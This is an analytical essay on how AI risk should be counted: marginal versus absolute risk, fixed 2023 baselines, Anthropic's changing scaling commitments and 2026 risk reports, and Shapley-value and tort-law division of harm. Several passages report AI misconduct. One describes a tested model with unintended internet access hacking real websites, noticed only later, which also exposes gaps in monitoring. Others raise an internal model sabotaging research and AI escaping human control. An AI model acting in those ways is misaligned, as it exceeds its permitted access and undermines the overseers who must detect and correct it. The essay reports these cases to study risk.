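*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists four kinds of baseline still in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model, and competitors' models. A company that compares each model with its previous one can raise the baseline on its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using existing models as the baseline, particularly for open-weight models, and calls the practice a "slippery slope".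 It accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can help assess a particular release, but warns that relying on this baseline could let the total risk from AI grow exponentially.

Chen and Alaga share this concern about a shift towards post-AI baselines. Each model may look safe because it adds only a little risk to that of earlier models, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Every company could measure its own increment correctly and still miss the growth in total risk, because the baseline already includes the earlier increments. The total grows faster if companies tolerate a larger increase each time.

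They make three recommendations to developers:

- State whether a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline is being used.
- Be more open about the factors that affect risk.
- Prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

Naming the baseline takes a company almost no effort, and a company that has estimated both figures could publish both. Reducing the combined risk is much harder, because no company controls what the others release.

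### How Anthropic has used a fixed baseline

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, assigned models to safety levels according to the risk they added to a baseline without other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information made available by other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Williams and colleagues describe one narrow exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments.

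According to the Frontier Model Forum, by 2025 Anthropic was comparing a model's danger before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, and it considered competitors only when deciding which safeguards to require, much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still refers to 2023 in a footnote to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon, when the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. The footnote's example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

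The 2023 baseline in that footnote affects which models cross the threshold. Suppose a competitor releases a model that can replace the specialist, and Anthropic's next model can do the same work. With 2023 as the baseline, both models cross the threshold. If "otherwise" meant today's world, Anthropic's model would not cross it, because a team could already use the competitor's model instead of recruiting the specialist.

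But crossing a threshold does not determine what a company will do next. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if it paused alone. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

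Under the new policy, if Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' systems "unavoidably" pose, it must publish what it knows about those systems and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. When these conditions apply depends heavily on what counts as "unavoidably", since a competitor could still decide not to publish its next model even though nobody can withdraw one whose weights are already public.

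### Freezing a date or removing AI

Companies use different fixed baselines. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological risk excludes chatbots from early 2023, but Anthropic's includes them, so the two companies' results are not directly comparable.

One way to hold a baseline fixed is to freeze the whole world at a chosen date. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a static historical standard and contrasts it with marginal risk assessment, which it defines as comparison with what is already possible today. It objects that a static standard ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. The other way is to remove only the AI and let the rest of the world change, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it allowed for better defences.

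A baseline frozen at a past year can give a quite different answer from one that removes only the new AI from the present. Suppose, with invented figures, that ransomware cost companies $100 million in 2023 and $160 million in 2026, and that it would have cost $130 million in 2026 without any new AI, because more criminals had taken it up. Against the frozen 2023 baseline, AI appears to have added $60 million, when it actually added $30 million. Removing only the AI gives the right answer, but assessors have to estimate the $130 million, whereas the $100 million comes from records.

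Anthropic met this difficulty in a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the expected rate, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly to the research. In July 2026 the company decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools, because a steady trend might continue. It therefore gave the comparison with past progress priority over the comparison with a present without those tools. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

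*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense. Unlike the risk of fraud, the risk that a language model escapes human control did not exist before language models, so all of it is marginal risk when measured against a pre-AI baseline.

### What the figure is good for

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it does not measure what withholding a model would achieve. In the invented example, withholding the new model lowers expected harm by 2 units, from 12 to 10. The fixed baseline instead gives 7 units for the harm the model would add to the 2023-level world, or 10 for the harm newer AI has added altogether.

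A threshold based on 2023 also becomes less useful for telling releases apart. The first model to cross it stands out, but after a few years every leading model may be above it. The company then needs another comparison to decide which models to worry about most.

The Frontier Model Forum objects on more practical grounds that a company holding to a static standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will act for long solely on its estimate of risk against a pre-AI baseline. But it doesn't justify abandoning the measurement, because a company can publish the estimate and still decide to release the model.

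This baseline gets harder to measure every year. An experiment needs a control group without modern AI, but search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Many participants have also learned to work with chatbots, and some will have learned part of their biology from one. Researchers can partly recreate the conditions of 2023 with open-weight models from that year, which they can still run, but the best models of 2023 were hosted and remain available only while their developers keep running them. Researchers could also reuse results from old control groups, but only if the tasks and participants were similar enough.

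*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* draws its baseline from historical attack rates, which have the same weakness. As attackers adopt AI, new figures no longer describe a world without language models, so assessors have to project forward from increasingly old data. If each new team has to guess again what the baseline would look like today, the baseline is not really fixed.

Defenders of the pre-AI baseline can reply that it is more relevant to a regulator's decisions than to a company's. A company controls only the release of its own model, whereas a regulator can make a rule for all companies. In the earlier case of three equivalent models, each company correctly found that withholding its own would change nothing, but a rule that stopped all three would have prevented 10 units of harm a year. In this sense, using a pre-AI baseline is still consequential accounting, applied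 to a rule for all companies.

The figure can also help a regulator decide whether to focus on AI. If newer AI accounts for 10 of the 12 units of expected harm, rules for AI developers could make a large difference. If it accounts for only 1, the regulator might do better to focus on policing or on securing computer networks. But even a regulator cannot restore the 2023 baseline, because people will keep their copies of the open-weight models released since then. The 10 units are therefore the most that restrictions on newer models could prevent, and the actual reduction would probably be smaller.

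## The view that absolute risk should decide

On this view, a developer may not impose an unacceptable risk on people just because other developers do. It should estimate its own model's absolute risk and withhold the model if that risk is too high. Absolute risk is not measured against a baseline, so the developer cannot lower its estimate by choosing a convenient one.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, judge the safety frameworks of five AI companies by a standard of this kind. They argue that a developer should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society, including dangers it may have failed to anticipate or detect, and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They find that none of the five frameworks states how much remaining risk the company would accept or includes provisions for assigning probabilities to risks.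 NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

### Laboratories, aircraft and trains

Critics of marginal risk sometimes compare AI companies with laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more contagious or deadlier. If a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, hardly anyone would think that the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory excused it. The earlier aviation example relies on the same intuition.

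The laboratory example is persuasive, but the second laboratory is also unacceptable when judged by its marginal risk. One such laboratory has about an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21.4% chance between them if their accidents are independent. The second therefore adds about 10 percentage points, nearly as much as it would if it were the only one.

The two views disagree when one danger can replace another. Suppose neither laboratory ever has an accident, but a gang wants to steal the virus and can rob either one equally easily. The second laboratory then adds no risk, and better locks there would achieve nothing until the first laboratory had them too. Someone who judges by absolute risk would still require the locks. Misuse of AI resembles the theft when misusers have good substitutes, while misalignment is more like the accidents.

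GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), the European transport rule mentioned earlier, lies somewhere between the two views. It compares a new system with the state of the art, but doesn't subtract existing systems' risk from the new system's. A company that relaxes its safeguards under a competitor clause points to a competitor with weak safeguards rather than to the state of the art.

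GAMAB would not satisfy someone who wants absolute risk to decide. If the safest existing model is too dangerous, a new one that matches it is too dangerous as well. Matching existing systems makes more sense for railways, which, unlike AI models, have long accident records and a level of risk that passengers have come to accept.

### Choosing the limit

An absolute limit avoids the problem of the three equivalent models, where each company could truthfully claim that its model adds no risk. Any one of the models could enable attacks that do 10 units of harm a year, so each would exceed a limit of, say, 2 units. If all three companies observed the limit, the harm would fall to zero.

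The limit itself is harder to justify. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers would use a new model to do 3 units of harm a year, while defenders would use it to prevent 4. Releasing the model would reduce harm overall, but a fixed limit of 2 units would forbid it. Collman and colleagues' version could allow the release, because they weigh risk against benefits. They would then need a way to compare the two, and to decide whether a benefit to customers can justify a danger to people who never use the model.

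An absolute estimate can also be harder to make than a comparison, because the assessor has to predict how often people will attempt attacks, how often the attacks will succeed and how much damage they will do. The estimate also depends on the model's safeguards. For an open-weight model, the assessor has to assume that some users will remove them, so the remaining risk may be close to that of the model without safeguards.

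### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic tried to follow an absolute standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. The first version also committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues point out that a revised version left this out.

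The commitment always had an exception, which at first covered only the "extreme emergency" described earlier. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic widened it in October 2024. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

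| Version | Anthropic's commitment | How competitors could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Keep risks from its models below acceptable levels | It might loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | It might lower safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing protections and report on the remaining risk | It would strengthen safeguards if competitors did, or if it had a clear lead |

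Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the earlier commitment as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. That was not strictly true after October 2024. In an analysis published with the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. They fault Anthropic for failing to correct the many people who nevertheless took the promise to pause as binding.

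They also point out that the previous version started with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not follow, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that the company will strengthen under certain conditions. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned a higher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models' weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

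### Why Anthropic gave up the absolute commitment

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It called this a collective action problem and feared that it would also lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous,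 and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Anthropic also found governments slow to act, and one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

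Uncertainty about thresholds is a problem for any absolute rule, even one that every company follows. The more a company must give up when it crosses a threshold, the more reason it has to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund consider this a defect of the old policy. They add that if Anthropic had kept both the promise to pause and the exception for competitors, it would also have had a reason to describe its marginal risk as small when it was not.

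### What the current rules require

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It must explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, it must acknowledge this even when the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

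If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must also give the fuller account described earlier. It must compare itself with competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or developing more capable ones, and what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

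A company that relies on the marginal argument must at least show that it tried to change the situation. This requirement partly answers the complaint that marginal reasoning lets companies treat each other's recklessness as something they cannot change.

Ordinarily, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. But Anthropic's own staff write the report, and the policy does not define a "high" risk or a "major" role.

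Absolute risk determines what Anthropic has to disclose, but no level of it automatically obliges the company to stop. An appendix comes closer to the old commitment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must reduce risk overall at least as much as they do, and delay if necessary.

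Neither duty applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic expects a pause to do the least good in that situation, but the total risk may also be highest then. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause, and the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

### The 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new rules. METR reviewed its section on automated research and development, which covers the danger that AI could speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

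The second, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, treats that rating as unchanged but held with less confidence, because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models. METR described the February conclusion as "very low", which suggests that the rating had risen.

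Anthropic also had to revise its February judgement on chemical and biological weapons of existing kinds. It had filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until April 2026, it did not run them on its contractors' conversations with the models, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By ai.rud.is's count, two of the four threats, this one and misalignment, moved up in severity, but neither rose above "low". The episode shows that a company can misjudge its absolute risk even when it doesn't have to guess what its competitors are doing.

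The argument about misalignment shows how Anthropic arrives at such a rating. It divides misalignment into kinds, according to whether the company already knows about it and whether it appears across many situations or only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is then a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

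In a hypothetical example, a model has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards fail to prevent a tenth of that harm. The expected harm is then 2 units. If the safeguards actually fail to prevent half, the expected harm is 10 units. The calculation doesn't depend on competitors' models, but all three inputs are uncertain.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi is especially doubtful about Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would notice dangerous behaviour. In 141,006 instances during testing, a model had unintended access to the open internet. In three incidents it hacked real websites, and Anthropic found out only through a later review. thezvi still agrees with the "low" risk rating, partly because Anthropic allowed for errors in its own argument, and praises the company for reporting both absolute and marginal risk.

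These ratings fall short of what Collman and colleagues asked for. Anthropic had announced that the reports would "quantify risk", but a rating of "low" gives no number. A reader can't tell whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and for a catastrophe that difference is enormous. Nor can anyone add up such ratings across companies to find the industry's total risk.

The August report also discusses Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Withholding Model 2 prevents outsiders from misusing it through Anthropic's services, but doesn't prevent it from sabotaging research inside the company. An estimate of absolute risk includes the risk of sabotage, but an estimate of a release's marginal risk leaves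 it out, because Anthropic would use the model internally whether or not it released it.

### Whether one company should hold back

The main objection to an absolute standard is that one company may achieve little by following it alone, as in the example of the three equivalent models. If the company that holds back was also the most careful of the three, its customers will move to its less careful competitors, and it will have less money and influence to improve matters.

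Williams and Freund accept that this collective action problem is real, but they do not think it settles the matter. They argue that a pause would credibly signal that the company considered the danger serious, and might push others to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release would not have the same effect. They also argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should press harder for regulation than it has.

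Collman and colleagues question whether the careful company does as much good at the frontier as it believes. Anthropic's argument for staying there depends on its safety research and influence reducing risk by more than its models add. Writing before the 2026 policy, they knew of no published analysis in which Anthropic quantified both effects, and they suspected that an honest one would show an unacceptable risk. Their suspicion is not evidence, but a company that relies on this argument should be able to support it.

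Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They value the risk reports, especially for covering models used only inside the company, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They think that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

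In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's own plan for that threshold includes outside review of its risk reports and closer monitoring of its AI development, but no general duty to stop.

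On November 30, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI, even when many can build it. The pause weakens the claim that a leading company cannot hold back alone, although it is narrower than the original commitment, which covered training as well as deployment. It is too early to tell whether competitors will follow or take Anthropic's customers.

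The objection is also weaker against withholding a model's weights than against pausing development. A developer that keeps its weights private can keep training models, selling access to them and studying their safety, so it need not fall behind. It does give up the benefits of an open release, and someone who wants to misuse a model may still download a competitor's.

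## The view that total risk should be divided among its contributors

When several releases make the same harm possible, adding up either their marginal risks or their absolute risks gives the wrong total. In the earlier example of three equivalent models, any of which would let attackers do 10 units of harm a year, the marginal risks sum to zero and the absolute risks sum to 30. A court that wants the companies to pay for the damage needs three figures that sum to 10.

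Attributional accounting divides the total risk among its contributors. With three identical models, the obvious division is a third each. The division is less obvious when the models differ or when an attacker needs two of them together, so the assessor needs a general rule.

### The Shapley value

One such rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to calculate what each player in a cooperative game could expect to receive. To apply it to harm, an assessor imagines the contributors arriving one at a time and records how much harm each adds. The amount usually depends on which others came before it, so the assessor repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each contributor.

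Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives the formula, which in plainer notation is:

share of contributor i = sum over every group S that includes i of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of contributors, s is the number in group S, and v(S) is the harm that would occur if only the members of S acted. The exclamation mark means factorial. For example, 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1. The factorials give the fraction of all orders in which i arrives after the rest of S and before everyone else. With three contributors, the fraction is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two groups in which i arrives second, and 1/3 when i arrives last.

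Shapley derived the formula from three conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the total, and a contributor who never adds anything to any group has a share of zero.
- **Symmetry:** swapping the contributors' names makes no difference, so two who play the same part have equal shares.
- **Linearity:** if two sources of harm are combined, each contributor's shares of them add up. An assessor can therefore divide the harm from fraud and the harm from cyberattacks separately, then add the results if both are in the same unit.

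No other formula satisfies all three axioms, so anyone who accepts them has to accept the Shapley value. Symmetry is the easiest to dispute when the shares are meant to represent blame. If two models are equally useful to attackers, their developers get equal shares, even if one developer tested its model carefully and the other did not test at all.

### Three developers who could each cause the same disaster

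In a hypothetical case, three developers are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and any such system has a 90% chance of being misaligned. The first system built will prevent later disasters if it is aligned and kill everyone if it is misaligned.

The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The total risk is 90% of that, or 89.28%. Adding the developers in any order gives these figures:

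| Developers at work | Total risk | Points added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72 |
| Two | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| Three | 89.28% | 2.88 |

Each developer can say that the other two would carry on without it, and that it therefore adds only 2.88 points. This method treats every contributor as the last to arrive. It assigns 8.64 points to the three developers together and the other 80.64 to nobody.

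Under the Shapley value, each developer arrives first, second and third equally often, so its share is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88, or 29.76 points. The three shares sum to 89.28 points.

The two methods differ widely here because the developers so often duplicate one another. If each had only a 1% chance of building the system, it would be rare for more than one to succeed. The total risk would be about 2.67%, and last-arrival accounting would assign all but about 0.03 percentage points of it.

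The gap also depends on whether the developers succeed or fail together. Suppose all three rely on the same technique, with an 80% chance that they all succeed and a 20% chance that they all fail. The total risk is 72%. Last-arrival accounting assigns none of it to any developer, because any two would produce the same risk as all three, while the Shapley value assigns each developer 24 percentage points.

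### A base model and a fine-tune

The opposite error occurs when contributors cause harm only in combination. Suppose a developer publishes a base model that cannot help with a certain attack. Someone else publishes a fine-tune, a set of changes to the model's weights that is useless without the original. Attackers use the two together to cause 6 units of harm a year.

If the base model had stayed private, there would have been no harm, so last-arrival accounting assigns all 6 units to its developer. It also assigns 6 to whoever made the fine-tune, for the same reason, so the total is 12, twice the actual harm. The Shapley value averages what each contributor adds over the two possible orders of arrival. Each adds nothing when arriving first and 6 when arriving second, so each share is 3.

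Last-arrival accounting undercounts contributors that can replace one another (substitutes) and overcounts those that need one another (complements). Real cases may involve both. Suppose two developers publish equivalent base models, and a third party publishes training data that can be used to remove the safeguards from either. Attackers need the data and at least one model to cause the harm, which is again 6 units.

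Last-arrival accounting now assigns 6 units to the data's publisher and none to the two developers. These amounts sum to the right total only because the two errors cancel out. The Shapley value assigns 4 units to the publisher and 1 to each developer. The publisher's share is larger because attackers need the data but only one of the two models.

### Why courts relaxed the but-for test

To decide who should pay for harm that several people caused, courts usually begin with the but-for test, which exonerates anyone whose conduct made no difference to the outcome. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes a standard problem with this test. Two campers each fail to put out a fire, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the test exonerates both campers.

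American lawyers have a wider test, known as NESS, which asks whether someone's conduct was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Suppose three people push a parked car over a cliff by leaning on it, when any two would have been enough. No one person was necessary or sufficient, but each was a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so all three count as causes. Ferey and Dehez go further and use the Shapley value to measure each person's contribution. They argue that an unnecessary contribution can still be nonzero.

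In the asbestos example from Williams and colleagues, exposure at any two of five mines is enough to cause cancer, so the example has the same structure as the car example. All five mine owners count as causes under NESS, and each has a Shapley value of one fifth. Williams and colleagues add that an AI company that had dropped a safeguard could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

The leading British asbestos case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), concerned a different difficulty. Arthur Fairchild had inhaled asbestos dust while working for more than one employer, and died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not determine which exposure had caused it. The Court of Appeal rejected his widow's claim because she could not show that he would probably have stayed healthy if a particular party had protected him. The House of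 Lords relaxed that test and allowed her appeal.

Either difficulty could arise with AI misuse. Investigators may know which model an attacker used but find that several others would have worked equally well. Or they may find the damage but never learn which model the attacker used.

### Whether each party pays a share or the whole

A court that finds several parties responsible still has to decide how much each should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer liable only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma the same year. As the UK Supreme Court explained in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), any employer that materially increased the risk is now "jointly and severally liable", so a victim can recover the full amount from any one such employer. The court held the company in that case liable even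 though it had increased a woman's asbestos exposure by only 18% over what she breathed in from the general environment.

Under joint liability, victims can recover full damages even if one of the employers has gone bankrupt. The employer that pays will want some of its money back from the others, and Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for those claims. British courts already make each defendant pay only for its own share of diseases such as asbestosis, which get worse with each exposure.

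The Supreme Court of California used a different kind of share, market share, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and nobody could tell whose tablets her mother had taken. The court let Sindell sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would owe a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the tablets her mother took.

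The majority reasoned that over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm that its own tablets had done. Justice Richardson, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that a company might have to pay a particular victim even though it had very probably played no part in her injury. This objection is serious if liability is about justice between one victim and one company, but it matters less if the purpose is to make each company pay for the harm its product causes.

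Under market-share liability, the court in Sindell charged each company for the tablets it sold, not for the smaller number of injuries it could have prevented by withdrawing from the market. According to Sindell's complaint, pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. If one manufacturer had withdrawn, many patients would presumably have taken another company's DES and suffered the same harm.

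The rule would be hard to apply to AI, because models differ far more than tablets made from one formula. A popular model with strong safeguards may do less harm than an obscure one without any, so user or download counts would be a poor guide to responsibility. Market share would make more sense if the models were nearly identical and the misuse left no trace of which one the attacker used.

### Dividing liability along the AI supply chain

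Responsibility for an AI system can also be divided among the companies that develop and deploy it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a case in which one company supplies training data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. A victim would struggle to prove how much each company contributed. The paper proposes a rule modelled on Superfund, the American scheme for cleaning up polluted land, in which each party is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, which know more than victims do about what they built.

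*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would assign liability for a failure in one layer of an AI system to whoever controls that layer. This rule is straightforward for a hosted model but ambiguous for an open-weight one, because the developer chose to publish the model but has no control over downloaded copies. The paper notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive already extends strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, to the makers of defective components and software.

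*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a more detailed calculation, which would estimate how much each component of a system contributed to a harm, trace the components to the parties responsible for them, and score each party from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of responsibility. Somebody would have to decide how much weight each dimension deserves. The method also depends on records of what each component did, and those records may not exist for an open-weight model on a private computer.

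Ferey and Dehez address part of this weighting problem in a companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016). They show that a weighted version of the Shapley value corresponds to the two steps American legal guidance recommends for dividing damages, first by causation and then by responsibility. A court could use the weighted version to charge a careless developer more than a careful one for the same joint harm, which the ordinary Shapley value does not allow.

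Some contributors will be unable to pay or impossible to find. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that American rules that reallocate these contributors' shares usually divide them among the remaining parties in proportion to fault. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to a base model's developer, 30% to an anonymous fine-tuner and 20% to a hosting company. If nobody can find the fine-tuner, the developer's share rises to about 71% and the hosting company's to about 29%. A large developer at the start of a chain could therefore pay for much of the harm other people caused with its model.

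### How shares affect a company's incentives

The threat of liability can encourage companies to take precautions, but under the but-for test that threat may disappear when several companies are careless at once. Suppose each of the three companies with equivalent models could prevent misuse of its own model with safeguards that cost the equivalent of 2 units of harm, and the law treats failing to install them as negligent. If none installs safeguards, attackers do 10 units of harm. No company is liable under the but-for test, because attackers could have done the same harm with the other two models, so no company has a legal incentive to install safeguards.

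The same rule also allows a good outcome. If two companies have installed safeguards, the third would be liable for all 10 units if it did not, so it installs them too. Earlier economists had emphasised this possibility, but Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, show that the bad outcome can also persist when the parties' marginal contributions sum to less than the total harm.

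Shapley shares remove the bad outcome in this example. If one company is negligent, it owes 10 units. If two are negligent, they owe 5 each, and if three are, they owe about 3.3 each. Each share exceeds the 2 units that safeguards cost, so every company installs safeguards whatever it expects the others to do. Lando and Schweizer find that both the Shapley value and NESS give optimal incentives when the parties act at the same time.

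But developers usually release models one after another. Suppose two of the models are already public without safeguards, and nobody can recall them. Safeguards on the third would cost 2 units and prevent no harm, because attackers would use the other two. Its developer would still install the safeguards to avoid owing 3.3 units. A liability rule announced before the first release might have prevented the harm, but now it only makes the third developer waste money.

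### Parfit's objection to shares

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that shares are the wrong basis for deciding what to do. He imagines 100 miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people are ready to save them all by standing on a platform that raises a lift. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so choosing the larger share leaves ten people to die.

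In a second case, only four people are available and all four are needed to save 100 lives. One of them could instead save 50 other people by going elsewhere. That person's share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so comparing shares favours leaving, although 100 people would then die instead of 50. Parfit concluded that a person choosing between two acts should compare everything that would happen after each.

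Shapley shares lead to the same mistakes, because rescuers who play identical parts receive equal shares. They also lead to mistakes about model releases. In the three-developer case, each developer's share is 29.76 points, but withdrawing alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88. In the fine-tuning case, the base model's share is 3 units, but withholding it would prevent all 6. If releasing it brought benefits worth 4 units, its developer might publish because the benefits exceed the share, even though they are smaller than the harm that withholding would prevent.

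*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending Parfit, adds that shares depend on facts that seem irrelevant to the decision. If someone pays a courier to deliver life-saving medicine, the two split the credit, but if a robot delivers it, the payer gets all the credit. By the same reasoning, a base model's share of harm would double if a program rather than a person had produced the fine-tune, even though withholding the base model would prevent the same harm either way.

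The post presents the matter as settled, but one reader replied that assigning credit and choosing what to do are different tasks. That seems right, because Parfit's cases show that shares are a bad guide for someone who still has a choice, but not that a court should make two people each pay the full amount for the same injury.

### Judging what a group does together

Parfit also rejected the idea that only the effects of a single act matter. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither shooter changes the outcome. Yet both act wrongly, because their acts together kill the victim. This view does not require assigning half of the death to each shooter.

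Parfit defined such a group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the three equivalent models, the group is all three developers, since any one release makes the attack possible. A fourth developer whose model could not help with the attack is not a member, even though withholding all four models would also have prevented the harm.

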